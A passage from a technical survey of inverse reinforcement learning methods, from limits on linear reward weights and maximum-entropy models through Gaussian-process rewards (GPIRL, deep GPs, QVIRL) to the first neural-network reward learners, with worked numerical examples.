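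In a third test, the algorithm had no expert and looked for the best policy under the worst allowed weights. That policy again drove at medium speed without collisions. On these measures, watching the bad driver had added nothing, and the good behaviour came from the features.

Fixing the signs of the weights in advance is useful if the engineer chooses them correctly, but harmful otherwise. None of the allowed weights can describe a driver who wants to hit other cars, so a learner shown Abbeel and Ng's most aggressive driving style would drive carefully instead. Syed and Schapire suggest including both a feature and its negative when the sign is uncertain. Including both for every feature restores the original class of reward functions, but the learner is then no longer guaranteed to improve on the expert.

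The limit on the weights also affects how much data the method needs. For the example above, ignoring errors in planning and estimation, Syed and Schapire's bound gives about 11,500 demonstrations for 15 features and 14,100 for 64, because it grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The saving comes from their proof, not their new algorithm, and they believe it also applies to Abbeel and Ng's method.

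The reason is visible in the learner with gaps of 2, 1 and 1. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, mention several linear classes that differ only in how they limit the weights. Each limit leads to a different measure of the learner's worst loss:

| Limit on the weights | Worst loss over the class | For gaps of 2, 1 and 1 | Growth of the data bound |
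|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, summing to one | Largest shortfall on one feature | 2 | log k |
| Vector of length at most 1 | Straight-line distance | 2.4 | k log k |
| Each weight between −1 and 1 | Sum of all the gaps | 4 | k² log k |

In the last case, small errors on many features can add up, so every average must be more accurate. The short list of features is therefore only half of the restriction. With one feature for each of the 16,384 squares, Syed and Schapire's formula gives about 24,000 demonstrations instead of 44 million. But the rewards of all the squares must then add up to one, which rules out most rewards of any practical size.

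### A penalty on the length of the weight vector

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) worked on route planning for outdoor robots. They wanted weights learned on one map to work on others. They dropped the aim of matching feature expectations and looked for a reward that makes a planner choose the route a human had drawn.

The human's drawn route must outscore every alternative by a margin that grows with how much the alternative differs from it. The simplest measure of difference, L, counts the places on the planner's route that the human's route doesn't visit. A route that nearly matches the human's may score almost as well, but a path through the middle of a building must score much worse.

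On its own, this requirement is too easy to meet, for the reason that led Ng and Russell to cap their rewards: scaling up the weights widens any margin. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, explained in 2009 that the margin only means something if large weights have a cost. The method therefore minimises

(λ/2)‖w‖² + average of [max over routes of (w·f(route) + L(route)) − w·f(drawn route)],

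where f is a route's feature totals, ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and the average is over the training maps. Setting all the weights to zero makes the penalty vanish but leaves the second part equal to the largest L, so the degenerate reward is no longer free.

This penalty behaves differently from the sum of absolute values in Ng and Russell's programme. Suppose there is one alternative route with L = 1, and the drawn route has one more unit of a single feature. The best weight is 1 for any λ up to 1 and 1/λ after that, so it shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, whereas Ng and Russell's reward becomes zero at a threshold value of λ. The penalties also differ when two features always take the same value. The squared length is smallest when the features share the weight equally, but the sum of absolute values is the same however they split it.

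To fit the weights, the algorithm adds L to the reward, plans a route and compares its features with those of the drawn route. It then shrinks the weights slightly and moves them towards the drawn route's features. Adding L raises the reward of bad routes during training, so the drawn route has to outscore them by a margin.

In one test, Ratliff and colleagues sorted the pixels of a satellite image into five colour classes and drew a single example route. In a part of the image it had not been trained on, the planner followed roads if the example had followed a road, and kept under the trees if the example had done so. In another test, with laser data collected from a helicopter, a classifier predicted the next step correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time but still produced poor routes. Costs learned from regions that a person had labelled as low, medium or high also led to worse routes,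 even though the resulting maps looked right.

The penalty can also encode prior knowledge. Ratliff and colleagues suggest penalising the weights' distance from a designer's best guess instead of from zero. With few examples, the learned weights stay near the guess, and more examples can move them away from it.

### The maximum-entropy model and slack in feature matching

Both approaches have trouble with inconsistent experts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that maximum margin planning works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than everything else. The problem with feature matching is that many mixtures of policies match the same totals but may behave very differently, like the driver above who never changes lane.

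Ziebart and colleagues choose among all the probability distributions over routes that match the expert's average features. They take the one with the highest *entropy*, which means the most spread out. This adds no preference between routes beyond what the features require. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

P(route) = exp(w·f(route))/Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all routes. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by e, about 2.7. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

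The same weights also make the recorded routes as likely as possible. The gradient of the average log-likelihood, which shows how to adjust the weights, is

(expert's average features) − (model's average features).

If the expert uses motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. At the optimum, the model's expected feature counts match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

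Suppose two routes connect the same places, one by motorway and one by back roads, and the only feature is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back roads. If the driver takes the motorway on three trips out of four, the weight is log 3, or about 1.1. If the driver takes it on all four, the model matches the data only if the back roads have probability zero, so the weight grows without limit.

A penalty of β times the absolute value of the weight prevents this. With β = 0.1, the weight stops growing at log 9, or about 2.2, where the motorway's share under the model is 90 per cent, 0.1 below the recorded share. If the recorded share had been 55 per cent, the weight would have stayed at zero, because the model's share would already have been within 0.1 of it.

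Ziebart and colleagues cite a 2006 proof by Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire that, in general, penalising absolute weights is equivalent to letting each feature average differ from the expert's by up to a set amount. The designer can therefore choose the penalty based on the uncertainty in the data. For the motorway share, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.43 after ten trips and 0.04 after a thousand, at 95 per cent confidence, so the right penalty shrinks towards zero as recordings accumulate.

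The penalty protects against overfitting but doesn't remove the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. In this model, two sets of weights are indistinguishable if switching from one to the other changes the total reward of every route between the same two places by the same amount.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose satellite positioning records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips, roughly 1,850, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points:

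| Method | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Step-by-step choice model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum-entropy model | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences are statistically significant but not large. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route, which requires no learning, already predicts 72 per cent of the distance.

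In the step-by-step model, more rewarding actions are also exponentially more likely, but the model assigns probabilities separately at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The step-by-step model gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. The step-by-step model can also give the best route a lower probability than a worse one because the best route has more side roads.

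The ranking doesn't carry over to every problem. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven methods on a 16-by-16 grid with 16 block features. With enough data, Vroman's own method, which uses step-by-step choices, performed best, along with another that matches the expert's policy directly. A later version of the maximum-entropy method gave its highest weight to the wrong block. But it ran for only 100 iterations, while the others ran for 1,000, and Vroman repeated the experiment only five times.

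### Missing features

These penalties choose between weights, so none can make up for a feature that the engineer left out. Vroman built a ten-state task to show how serious a missing feature can be. Each state is red, striped, both or neither, and the expert is rewarded only in states that are both. From the starting state, going down leads to a rewarded state on every third step. Going right or up leads to a path that alternates endlessly between states that are only red and states that are only striped. Going left leads to states that are neither.

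The expert goes down, but no weights on "red" and "striped" make this the best choice. If the two weights add up to more than zero, alternating is better because it earns their sum every two steps, while going down earns it every three. If they add up to less than zero, the plain states are better. If they add up to zero, going down earns nothing and is at best tied.

Vroman's linear learner did worse than choosing at random. A variant that fitted the reward by ordinary regression gave both features a weight of zero, which is the degenerate reward again. A decision tree, which can represent "red and striped", learned the task from a few demonstrations. A linear method would also learn it if "red and striped" were added as a third feature. A weighted sum can represent complicated rewards because the features can be as complicated as the engineer likes, but the engineer has to think of those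 features.

In the maximum-entropy model, a missing feature can go undetected because its effects look like randomness. Suppose a driver changes lane only to pass slower cars, and the model has features for lanes but not for other cars. The fitted model will represent the driver's behavior as a mild preference for some lanes plus a good deal of noise. The designer can check whether the apparent noise depends on something in the recordings that the features leave out. If a richer model predicts new trips better, that is evidence that it does, but the designer has to think of trying one.

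*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and doesn't think of lava. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted, assuming that the engineer was likely to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the places they had in mind.

Their simplest version turns the problem back into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot calculates the feature totals it would collect by following the written reward in the training environment, and treats them as if they came from expert demonstrations. The number of imagined demonstrations depends on how reliable the engineer is assumed to be. The training environment has no lava, so these totals contain no information about lava's weight, and large negative values remain as plausible as they were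 at the start. The robot then samples several reward functions that fit the totals and chooses the path that does best when each step gets the lowest reward that any of them assigns.

The method kept the robot off the lava in simple grids where lava had its own feature. In a harder version, there was no lava feature, and the robot observed each square as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The method still avoided lava when the engineer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did much worse when the reward used the output of a classifier that could output only grass, dirt or the target. Such a classifier has to label lava as one of these three, and a single square mistaken for the target can be enough to attract the robot.

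The method detects unfamiliar situations, whether good or bad, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid even an unexpected pot of gold. The method also relies on linear rewards, and they expect it to fail if no weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward, for instance if the features are the red, green and blue values of each square.

### Building features automatically

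The other response is to let the algorithm construct the features. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, extended maximum margin planning by adding new features one at a time, each produced by a simple classifier or regression. *Learning to Search* presents a simpler successor called LEARCH, which learns a cost for each place on the map. Each round has three steps:

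1. Plan the cheapest route under the current costs, after lowering the cost of places far from the human's route so that the human's route has to win by a margin.
2. Label the places on the planned route +1, because their cost should rise, and those on the human's route −1, because theirs should fall.
3. Fit a regression that predicts these labels from the sensor readings, and use it to adjust the logarithm of the cost.

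Working with the logarithm keeps every cost above zero, which many route planners require. Almost any standard regression method can be used, so the cost no longer has to be a weighted sum of the sensor readings. The engineer still chooses the readings and the type of regression, but doesn't have to work out in advance which combinations of readings matter.

Ratliff and colleagues applied these methods to a four-legged robot, a robotic hand and Crusher, a large off-road vehicle tested over hundreds of kilometres of natural terrain. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes the work on Crusher. In the same year, Sergey Levine, Zoran Popović and Vladlen Koltun published FIRL, another method for constructing features. They turned to Gaussian processes a year later.

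Vroman found that more flexible rewards need more demonstrations, using a set of 3-by-3 grids where one feature marked the goal and two others were irrelevant. A learner with a constant reward never found the goal, while a linear learner performed as well as possible after five examples. Learners that could also use products of two or three features could represent the same reward, but Vroman says they needed 25 or more examples, although the listed runs stop at 20. These differences appeared only when Vroman tested the learners on new grids, not in the environment where the expert had acted.

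## 2011 to 2015: Gaussian process rewards

A weighted sum can't reserve a high reward for states that are both "red" and "striped" unless the engineer supplies that combination as a feature. With Gaussian process methods, the engineer still lists measurements that might matter, such as the distance to the nearest police car, but the algorithm learns how they combine. It assumes that states with similar measurements tend to earn similar rewards.

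### A probability distribution over functions

A *Gaussian process* describes uncertainty about a whole function, much as a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, describes uncertainty about one number. It treats the function's value at every input as an uncertain number, and assumes that the values at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution.

Two choices define the process. One is the average value before seeing any data, which is usually zero. The other is the *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common kernel for a single measurement x is

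k(x, x′) = β exp(−½λ(x − x′)²).

The variance β sets how far from zero the values tend to be, and λ sets how quickly their correlation fades with distance. If λ is 1, the correlation is 0.61 for values at inputs one unit apart, 0.14 at two units and 0.01 at three.

Suppose x is the distance, in car-lengths, between a speeding car and the nearest police car, and that speeding earns −1 at one car-length and 1 at three. The process predicts the reward at any other distance x* as

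k*ᵀK⁻¹u,

where u lists the two known rewards, K is the table of kernel values between the known points, and k* lists the kernel values between x* and each known point. The variance of the prediction is β − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*. With β and λ both 1, this gives:

| Car-lengths from the police car | Predicted reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
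| 5 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The predicted reward is 1.16 × k(x*, 3) − 1.16 × k(x*, 1). This is still a weighted sum, but its features now come from the kernel, as bumps centred on the known points.

At seven car-lengths the prediction has gone back to zero, and the standard deviation shows that the model has no information about that distance. A driver who is happy to speed three car-lengths from the police is presumably just as happy to speed at seven, so this kernel generalises poorly here.

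### How GPIRL learns a reward

In apprenticeship learning, nobody observes the reward. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) therefore treats u, the list of rewards at a chosen set of *inducing points*, as unknown. Its algorithm, GPIRL, adjusts these rewards until they explain the expert's actions, and they determine the reward everywhere else. Each inducing point is a combination of feature values rather than a place on the map, so the learned reward can be applied to a new map.

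With several features, the kernel has a separate relevance weight for each:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½[λ₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + λ₂(x₂ − x₂′)² + …]).

If the weight on distance to the nearest motorcycle is zero, two states that differ only in that distance must earn the same reward. GPIRL learns these weights too, so it has to discover which features matter. Each round of fitting has four steps:

1. Build K from the current variance and relevance weights.
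2. Predict the reward of every state from the current rewards at the inducing points.
3. Plan with those rewards, and calculate how likely the maximum-entropy model makes the recorded actions.
4. Adjust u, β and the relevance weights to increase the objective.

Leaving out a constant, the objective is

log P(demonstrations | r) − ½uᵀK⁻¹u − ½log|K| + log P(β, λ).

The first term measures the fit to the demonstrations. The second penalises rewards that are large, or that differ between points that are similar under the kernel. In the third, |K| is the determinant of K, which is small when the variance is low or the points are highly correlated, so this term favours kernels that allow only simple functions. The second and third terms make up the *marginal likelihood* that people normally use to choose a kernel. The last term is a prior on the kernel's settings.

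The second term resembles the penalty in maximum margin planning. If the kernel multiplied matching features and added up the products, every reward would be a weighted sum of the features, and the term would equal minus half the squared length of the weight vector.

To use the reward on a new map, GPIRL applies the prediction formula to the features of the new states and plans again. It uses the predicted mean and ignores the variance.

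### How the trivial reward comes back

Learning u creates a problem that ordinary regression doesn't have. For two inducing points with a correlation of 0.5, reducing the variance β from 1 to 0.01 raises −½log|K| from 0.14 to 4.7. If the outputs at those points had been observed as 1 and −1, the same change would lower −½uᵀK⁻¹u from −2 to −200, which would penalize a tiny variance. Levine and colleagues explain in a poster on the method that this penalty can disappear in GPIRL because u can shrink along with β. When u is zero, −½uᵀK⁻¹u is also zero, so the objective goes to infinity as β goes to zero, and the learned reward is zero everywhere.

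The demonstrations can't prevent this, because a zero reward makes every action equally likely, which lowers their log-likelihood by only a finite amount. With 32 demonstrations of eight steps and five possible actions at each step, the log-likelihood is −256 × log 5, or about −412, compared with 0 for a perfect fit. With 200 inducing points, each tenfold reduction in β adds 230 to the objective, so two such reductions add 460 and more than offset the poor fit.

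The relevance weights can cause the same failure. As they all approach zero, the correlations between rewards at different states approach 1 and |K| approaches zero. The rewards at the inducing points then have to be almost equal, so the learned reward is constant or zero.

Levine and colleagues use two safeguards. The first deals with inducing points that differ only in irrelevant features, which would otherwise have a correlation of exactly 1. Regression usually handles this by assuming noisy outputs, but here u contains the true rewards, so they instead assume a little noise in the positions of the inducing points. This adds 2σ², which they fix at 0.01, to the squared difference in each feature between any two points. With one relevant feature of weight 1, the highest possible correlation is then 0.995. But the relevance weights also multiply the noise, so its effect vanishes when they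 all go to zero, and it does not stop β from shrinking.

The second safeguard is to include −½tr(K⁻²) in the prior, which is minus half the sum of the squared entries of K⁻¹. Those entries become very large when one point's reward almost determines another's, or when β is small. For the two points with a correlation of 0.5:

| β | −½log\|K\| | −½tr(K⁻²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.2 | −0.02 | −2.2 |
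| 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | −222 | −220 |
| 0.01 | 4.7 | −22,222 | −22,217 |

The sum now peaks at a β of about 2.1 instead of rising without limit. A zero reward is still possible, but its bonus is now limited, so the demonstrations can outweigh it. If the demonstrations barely favour any action, the method may still return a reward close to zero, which seems right because an expert who acts at random may have no preferences to find.

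The strength of this prior depends on how the engineer spaces the inducing points. At β = 1, two points with a correlation of 0.99 receive a penalty of about 5,000 instead of 2.2. Closely spaced points therefore bias the method towards larger variances or relevance weights, whether or not the expert's behaviour supports them.

### Irrelevant features and sharp thresholds

The prior also includes a penalty of Σ log(λᵢ + 1) on the relevance weights λᵢ to remove irrelevant features. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the penalty, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09. A feature therefore has to improve the fit noticeably to get any weight, but after that the penalty barely limits how large the weight becomes. A sum of absolute values would add the same amount for both increases.

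The basic kernel favours smooth rewards, which suits a gradual preference for more space but not a rule such as "slow down within two car-lengths of the police". For such rules, Levine and colleagues first pass each feature through an S-shaped curve,

w(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ)),

where m is the location of the threshold and ℓ sets how gradual it is. With m = 2 and ℓ = 0.2, distances of 1, 3 and 7 car-lengths become 0.007, 0.993 and 1.000. The kernel now treats three and seven as nearly the same, so the predicted reward at seven car-lengths is about 1 instead of 0. GPIRL learns m and ℓ along with everything else. The reward can still vary in complicated ways near the threshold, so this is more flexible than fitting a single S-shaped reward.

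### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on *objectworld*, a square grid with coloured objects scattered at random. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30 per cent chance of moving it in a different random direction. Every object has an inner and an outer colour. The reward is positive if a square is within three squares of outer colour 1 and within two squares of outer colour 2, negative if only the first condition holds, and zero elsewhere. The inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors that do not affect the reward.

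The continuous features of each square are its distances to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. An alternative version replaces each distance with a series of yes-or-no features, such as "within three squares of outer colour 1". A 32-by-32 grid with two colours has 4 continuous or 128 yes-or-no features. Both conditions for a positive reward are among the yes-or-no features, but no weighted sum of them can express the requirement that both hold.

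To score a learned reward, Levine and colleagues computed the best policy for it and measured how much less true reward that policy earned than the truly optimal one. This measure is the *expected value difference*, and zero is a perfect score. They calculated it on the map where the expert had acted and on four new maps with the objects rearranged, and repeated each test on eight random environments. The experts were simulated and made random errors as the maximum-entropy model describes.

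The learners received between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each. With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards consistently led to policies as good as those from the true reward. Sixteen demonstrations contain only 128 actions, and the grid had 1,024 squares. In a second test, with 32 demonstrations, Levine and colleagues raised the number of colours from 2 to 12, and GPIRL still performed well.

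GPIRL's two main competitors failed for different reasons. The maximum-entropy method underfitted because its weighted sums couldn't represent the rule, even when a penalty on the absolute weights helped it ignore distractions. FIRL, which builds new features by combining the given ones, could represent the rule but assumed that the expert made no mistakes. It overfitted by learning an overly complicated reward that made the expert's random errors look optimal. GPIRL did better in this test because it combined a flexible reward with a model of an expert who makes mistakes.

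### Speeding past the police

The second test used a simulated three-lane motorway on which the learner could drive at up to four times the speed of the traffic. The other vehicles were cars and motorcycles, some of them police vehicles. The driver was to go as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. The reward for speed therefore depended on the distance to the police, a dependence that a weighted sum of separate speed and distance features can't capture.

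With yes-or-no features and simulated drivers, GPIRL was only slightly better than the other methods on the original motorway but much better on new ones. The other methods had found rewards that produced reasonable driving among the vehicles they had seen, but those rewards relied on the wrong features. With continuous features, the linear methods had trouble even on the original motorway.

Levine and colleagues also gave the learners between 2 and 16 demonstrations by human drivers. GPIRL again came closest to the intended policy, and did about as well as it had with simulated drivers. The researchers concluded that the maximum-entropy model is a reasonable description of human error. But the drivers were following a rule the experimenters had chosen, and people with their own reasons for speeding might be harder to model.

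"Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes" acknowledges that its tasks were chosen to be difficult for linear methods. It says the maximum-entropy method should do about as well as GPIRL when the engineer already has features whose weighted sum equals the reward. The experiments therefore show a benefit when the true reward depends on nonlinear combinations of known features, but they don't test what happens when a relevant feature is missing. GPIRL can't create that feature. If no feature records whether a vehicle belongs to the police, the kernel can't distinguish a police car from a civilian car whose recorded features are the same.

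### Cost and local optima

GPIRL inverts the matrix K in every round, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. Using one inducing point for every square of Abbeel and Ng's 128-by-128 grid would take about 4 trillion basic operations per round, compared with about 8 million for 200 points. If the number of inducing points is fixed, the time needed to predict rewards grows only linearly with the number of states, but the planning step must still cover every state.

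Levine and colleagues placed inducing points at the feature values of every state in the demonstrations and added some random ones. In principle, a reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points, but their best positions aren't known in advance. Newer Gaussian process methods can learn the positions. *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with several thousand inducing points for navigation tasks and up to ten thousand for locomotion, although it models state values instead of rewards.

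The objective can also have several peaks, so the result may depend on where the search starts. The S-shaped curves make this worse. As a threshold becomes sharper, moving it slightly barely changes the objective, and the search can get stuck with the threshold in the wrong place. Levine and colleagues had to restart the search from several random positions to find good solutions consistently.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) avoided part of this problem by turning demonstrations into preferences. If the expert turns left at a junction, their method records that left is better than each of the other actions. The probability of each preference increases with the gap in value between the two actions, and is 0.76 when the gap equals the assumed noise level σ. For a fixed kernel, finding the best rewards is then a convex problem, so any local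 optimum is also a global one. Choosing the kernel's settings is a separate, harder problem.

A zero reward makes both actions in every comparison equally likely to be preferred, so for a fixed kernel any reward that separates the actions correctly can improve the fit. However, Qiao and Beling's simpler method, for an expert whose whole policy is known, chooses the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior among those that make the expert optimal. If the prior is centred on zero, the method returns Ng and Russell's zero reward, so the designer needs to centre the prior on a better initial guess.

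In one of Qiao and Beling's tests, a weak car had to rock back and forth to escape from a valley. They divided its positions and speeds into 120 states and showed the learner the expert's choice in only 60. Planning with the predicted rewards got the car out about as quickly as planning with the true reward. They also tested their method on partial recordings of grid navigation, where it reached the teacher's goal more often than Ng and Russell's method, especially with few recordings. Both tests were small, and Ng and Russell's method was 12 years old.

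### Continuous control

GPIRL's planning step needs a list of states, which quickly becomes impractical for a car whose position, direction and speed vary continuously. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoids planning over all states by considering only small changes to the demonstrated path. The method favours reward functions under which a small change to the path doesn't increase the total reward and a larger one reduces it sharply. It keeps GPIRL's kernel, input noise and priors, and places the inducing points along the demonstrated paths.

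This also demands less of the expert. A skilled driver who takes every corner perfectly but chooses a roundabout route can still provide a useful demonstration, because the method doesn't compare the route with very different ones. However, it also ignores any information in the choice of route, even when the expert chose well.

Levine and Koltun tested a linear version alongside the Gaussian process one. In a navigation task with 25 features that suited the true reward, the linear version needed fewer demonstrations. On a simulated robot arm, they replaced such features with just the position of the arm's tip, and only the Gaussian process version learned the reward. This is the most direct evidence from the period that a larger class of reward functions helps when the features are poor but requires more demonstrations when they are good.

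They also recorded sixteen 13-second drives in each of three styles, about three and a half minutes per style, and compared the learned driving with further human drives from the same starting positions:

| Style | Average speed, learned / human | Time close behind other cars | Time close in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158 / 158 km/h | 3.5 / 3.5 s | 12.5 / 16.7 s |
| Evasive | 150 / 150 km/h | 7.2 / 4.5 s | 3.7 / 2.8 s |
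| Tailgating | 98 / 115 km/h | 111.0 / 99.5 s | 0.0 / 7.0 s |

The learned driving styles are easy to tell apart, but they match the human demonstrations unevenly. Compared with the human, the learned tailgater drove 15 per cent more slowly, and the learned evasive driver spent 60 per cent longer close behind other cars. As with Abbeel and Ng's driving styles, nobody knew the true reward, so these figures measure resemblance to the human's driving rather than lost value.

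### Deep Gaussian processes

GPIRL's kernel can rescale or ignore a feature, but it still assumes that states with similar relevant features have similar rewards. This assumption fails in Binaryworld, a grid in which the reward depends on the exact number of blue squares nearby. Changing the colour of one square can turn a reward of 1 into −1.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) stacks two Gaussian processes. The first turns the engineer's features into hidden features, and the second turns those into a reward. States that are close together in the original features can be far apart in the hidden ones. The method learns both stages together from the demonstrations, so the hidden features only need to help explain the expert's behavior.

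The extra stage also makes overfitting easier. To limit this, Jin and colleagues average over uncertainty in the hidden features and penalise the first stage for departing from its Gaussian process prior. They also use inducing points in both stages, which reduces the number of operations from order n³ to order nK², where n is the number of states and K here is the number of inducing points. For 1,024 states and 50 inducing points, that is roughly 2.6 million operations instead of 1.1 billion.

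They compared their method with GPIRL and several linear methods. On objectworld with 64 demonstrations, their method recovered a cleaner reward than GPIRL and lost less value on both the original and new maps. On Binaryworld, where they show rewards learned from 128 demonstrations, both Gaussian process methods did reasonably well on the original map, but the deep version was clearly better on new ones. On a motorway 32 car-lengths long, again with 64 demonstrations, the deep version's policy was the least likely to speed near the police.

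Jin and colleagues argue that most deep models need too much data for inverse reinforcement learning, and that deep Gaussian processes offer similar flexibility with less data. They did not test a neural network, so their results support the claim about deep Gaussian processes better than the claim about other deep models. The method represents uncertainty with a distribution over parts of the first stage, but uses single best estimates for the rewards at the inducing points and for predictions on new maps.

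### Kernel methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used kernels in other versions of the problem. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) applies them to traffic, where each driver's best route depends on what other drivers do. In the paper's example, drivers prefer the main road in light traffic and an alternative in heavy traffic. With four levels of congestion and two routes, a kernel reward with 12 parameters reproduced the drivers' policy with an error of 0.10 per cent, compared with 11.60 per cent for a linear reward with 10 parameters. Under the linear reward's policy, 48 per cent of drivers took the main road in heavy traffic, when only 20 per cent actually did.

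The linear reward failed because it added separate scores for the route and the congestion, so it had to favour the same route at every level of congestion. Anahtarci and colleagues deliberately left out features that combine the two, and note that including them would have made a perfect fit trivial. Four probabilities describe the whole policy, and the learner received exact averages instead of a sample of drives. The example therefore shows that the kernel can represent a route preference that depends on congestion, but not that it would generalise better from limited data.

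A kernel still restricts the reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes assuming that the expert's reward belongs to the kernel's class as the counterpart of assuming that a weighted sum is correct.

### Using the uncertainty

GPIRL discards the standard deviations in its predictions, but Levine and colleagues suggested two uses for them. A cautious planner could avoid states with very uncertain rewards, or the learner could ask the expert for demonstrations in those states. A related difficulty is that good experts rarely visit bad states. In 2016, Lee, Choi and Oh extended the Gaussian process approach to learn from examples of what not to do as well as what to do. In Oh's lecture slides *Gaussian Process Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this method recovers an objectworld reward more accurately than GPIRL.

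Following the suggestions requires a distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir had introduced *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* in 2007. It uses the demonstrations to update a prior over reward functions to a *posterior*, a distribution describing how plausible each reward is given the evidence. Their method drew many sample rewards from the posterior, which required solving a new planning problem repeatedly. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still identifies planning as the step that takes the most computation, and spreads the work over parallel processors.

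Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of that planning with a method called QVIRL. It models the total future reward from taking an action and then acting optimally, known as the action's *Q-value*. In continuous environments, the distribution over Q-values is a Gaussian process. Getting from Q-values to rewards takes a single step:

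R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average Q-value of the best action in the next state).

If γ = 0.9 and both Q-values are 10, the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. Computing Q-values from rewards would require planning.

Bajgar and colleagues tested how reliable the resulting uncertainty estimates were on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps on each. Ranges meant to contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time did so in 90 per cent of states for QVIRL and 89 per cent for ValueWalk, a slower sampling method. The figure was 52 per cent for AVRIL, an earlier fast method that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. The true rewards in this test came from a Gaussian distribution, which suits a method with a Gaussian prior, so the ranges may be less reliable elsewhere.

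Planning cautiously with these ranges helped little. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, QVIRL's ordinary policy scored 70.8 under the true reward and its cautious one 66.9. In the worst tenth of plausible rewards, where the cautious policy was meant to do better, it scored 49.7 against the ordinary policy's 49.0, a difference well within the margin of error. On the same measure, ValueWalk's cautious policy scored 62.1 and its ordinary one 59.9. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL represents extreme possibilities less accurately than average ones.

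The uncertainty was more useful for choosing demonstrations. On the grids, QVIRL picked starting states for new demonstrations almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, QVIRL's choices were much better than random ones. For a related method, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the expected number of requests needed to reach a good enough policy. The bound holds because each request before that point yields at least a minimum amount of information on average, and the prior leaves only a limited amount to learn.

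QVIRL can also learn from images, which earlier Bayesian methods could not. With 20 demonstrations of the video game Pong, it scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that doesn't estimate uncertainty. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701 and IQ-Learn 740. A neural network converts the images into the features that the kernel compares, so the engineer no longer has to choose them. But Bajgar and colleagues fit the posterior only on states for which they have data, and they recommend adding states from practice runs or other recordings to the expert's. Without these additions, the ranges are least dependable in unfamiliar states, which are the ones where a cautious planner relies on them most.

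## 2015 and 2016: the first neural-network rewards

A neural network doesn't need GPIRL's assumption that states with similar measurements earn similar rewards. It passes the measurements through layers of simple units, and each layer computes new features from the output of the one before. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) replaced the weighted sum in the maximum-entropy model with such a network. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained neural-network costs for a real robot and added two new penalties to keep those costs usable.

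### Training a network on differences in visits

In the linear maximum-entropy model, the learner adjusts the weights using the expert's average features minus the model's. For a network with weights θ, the adjustment becomes

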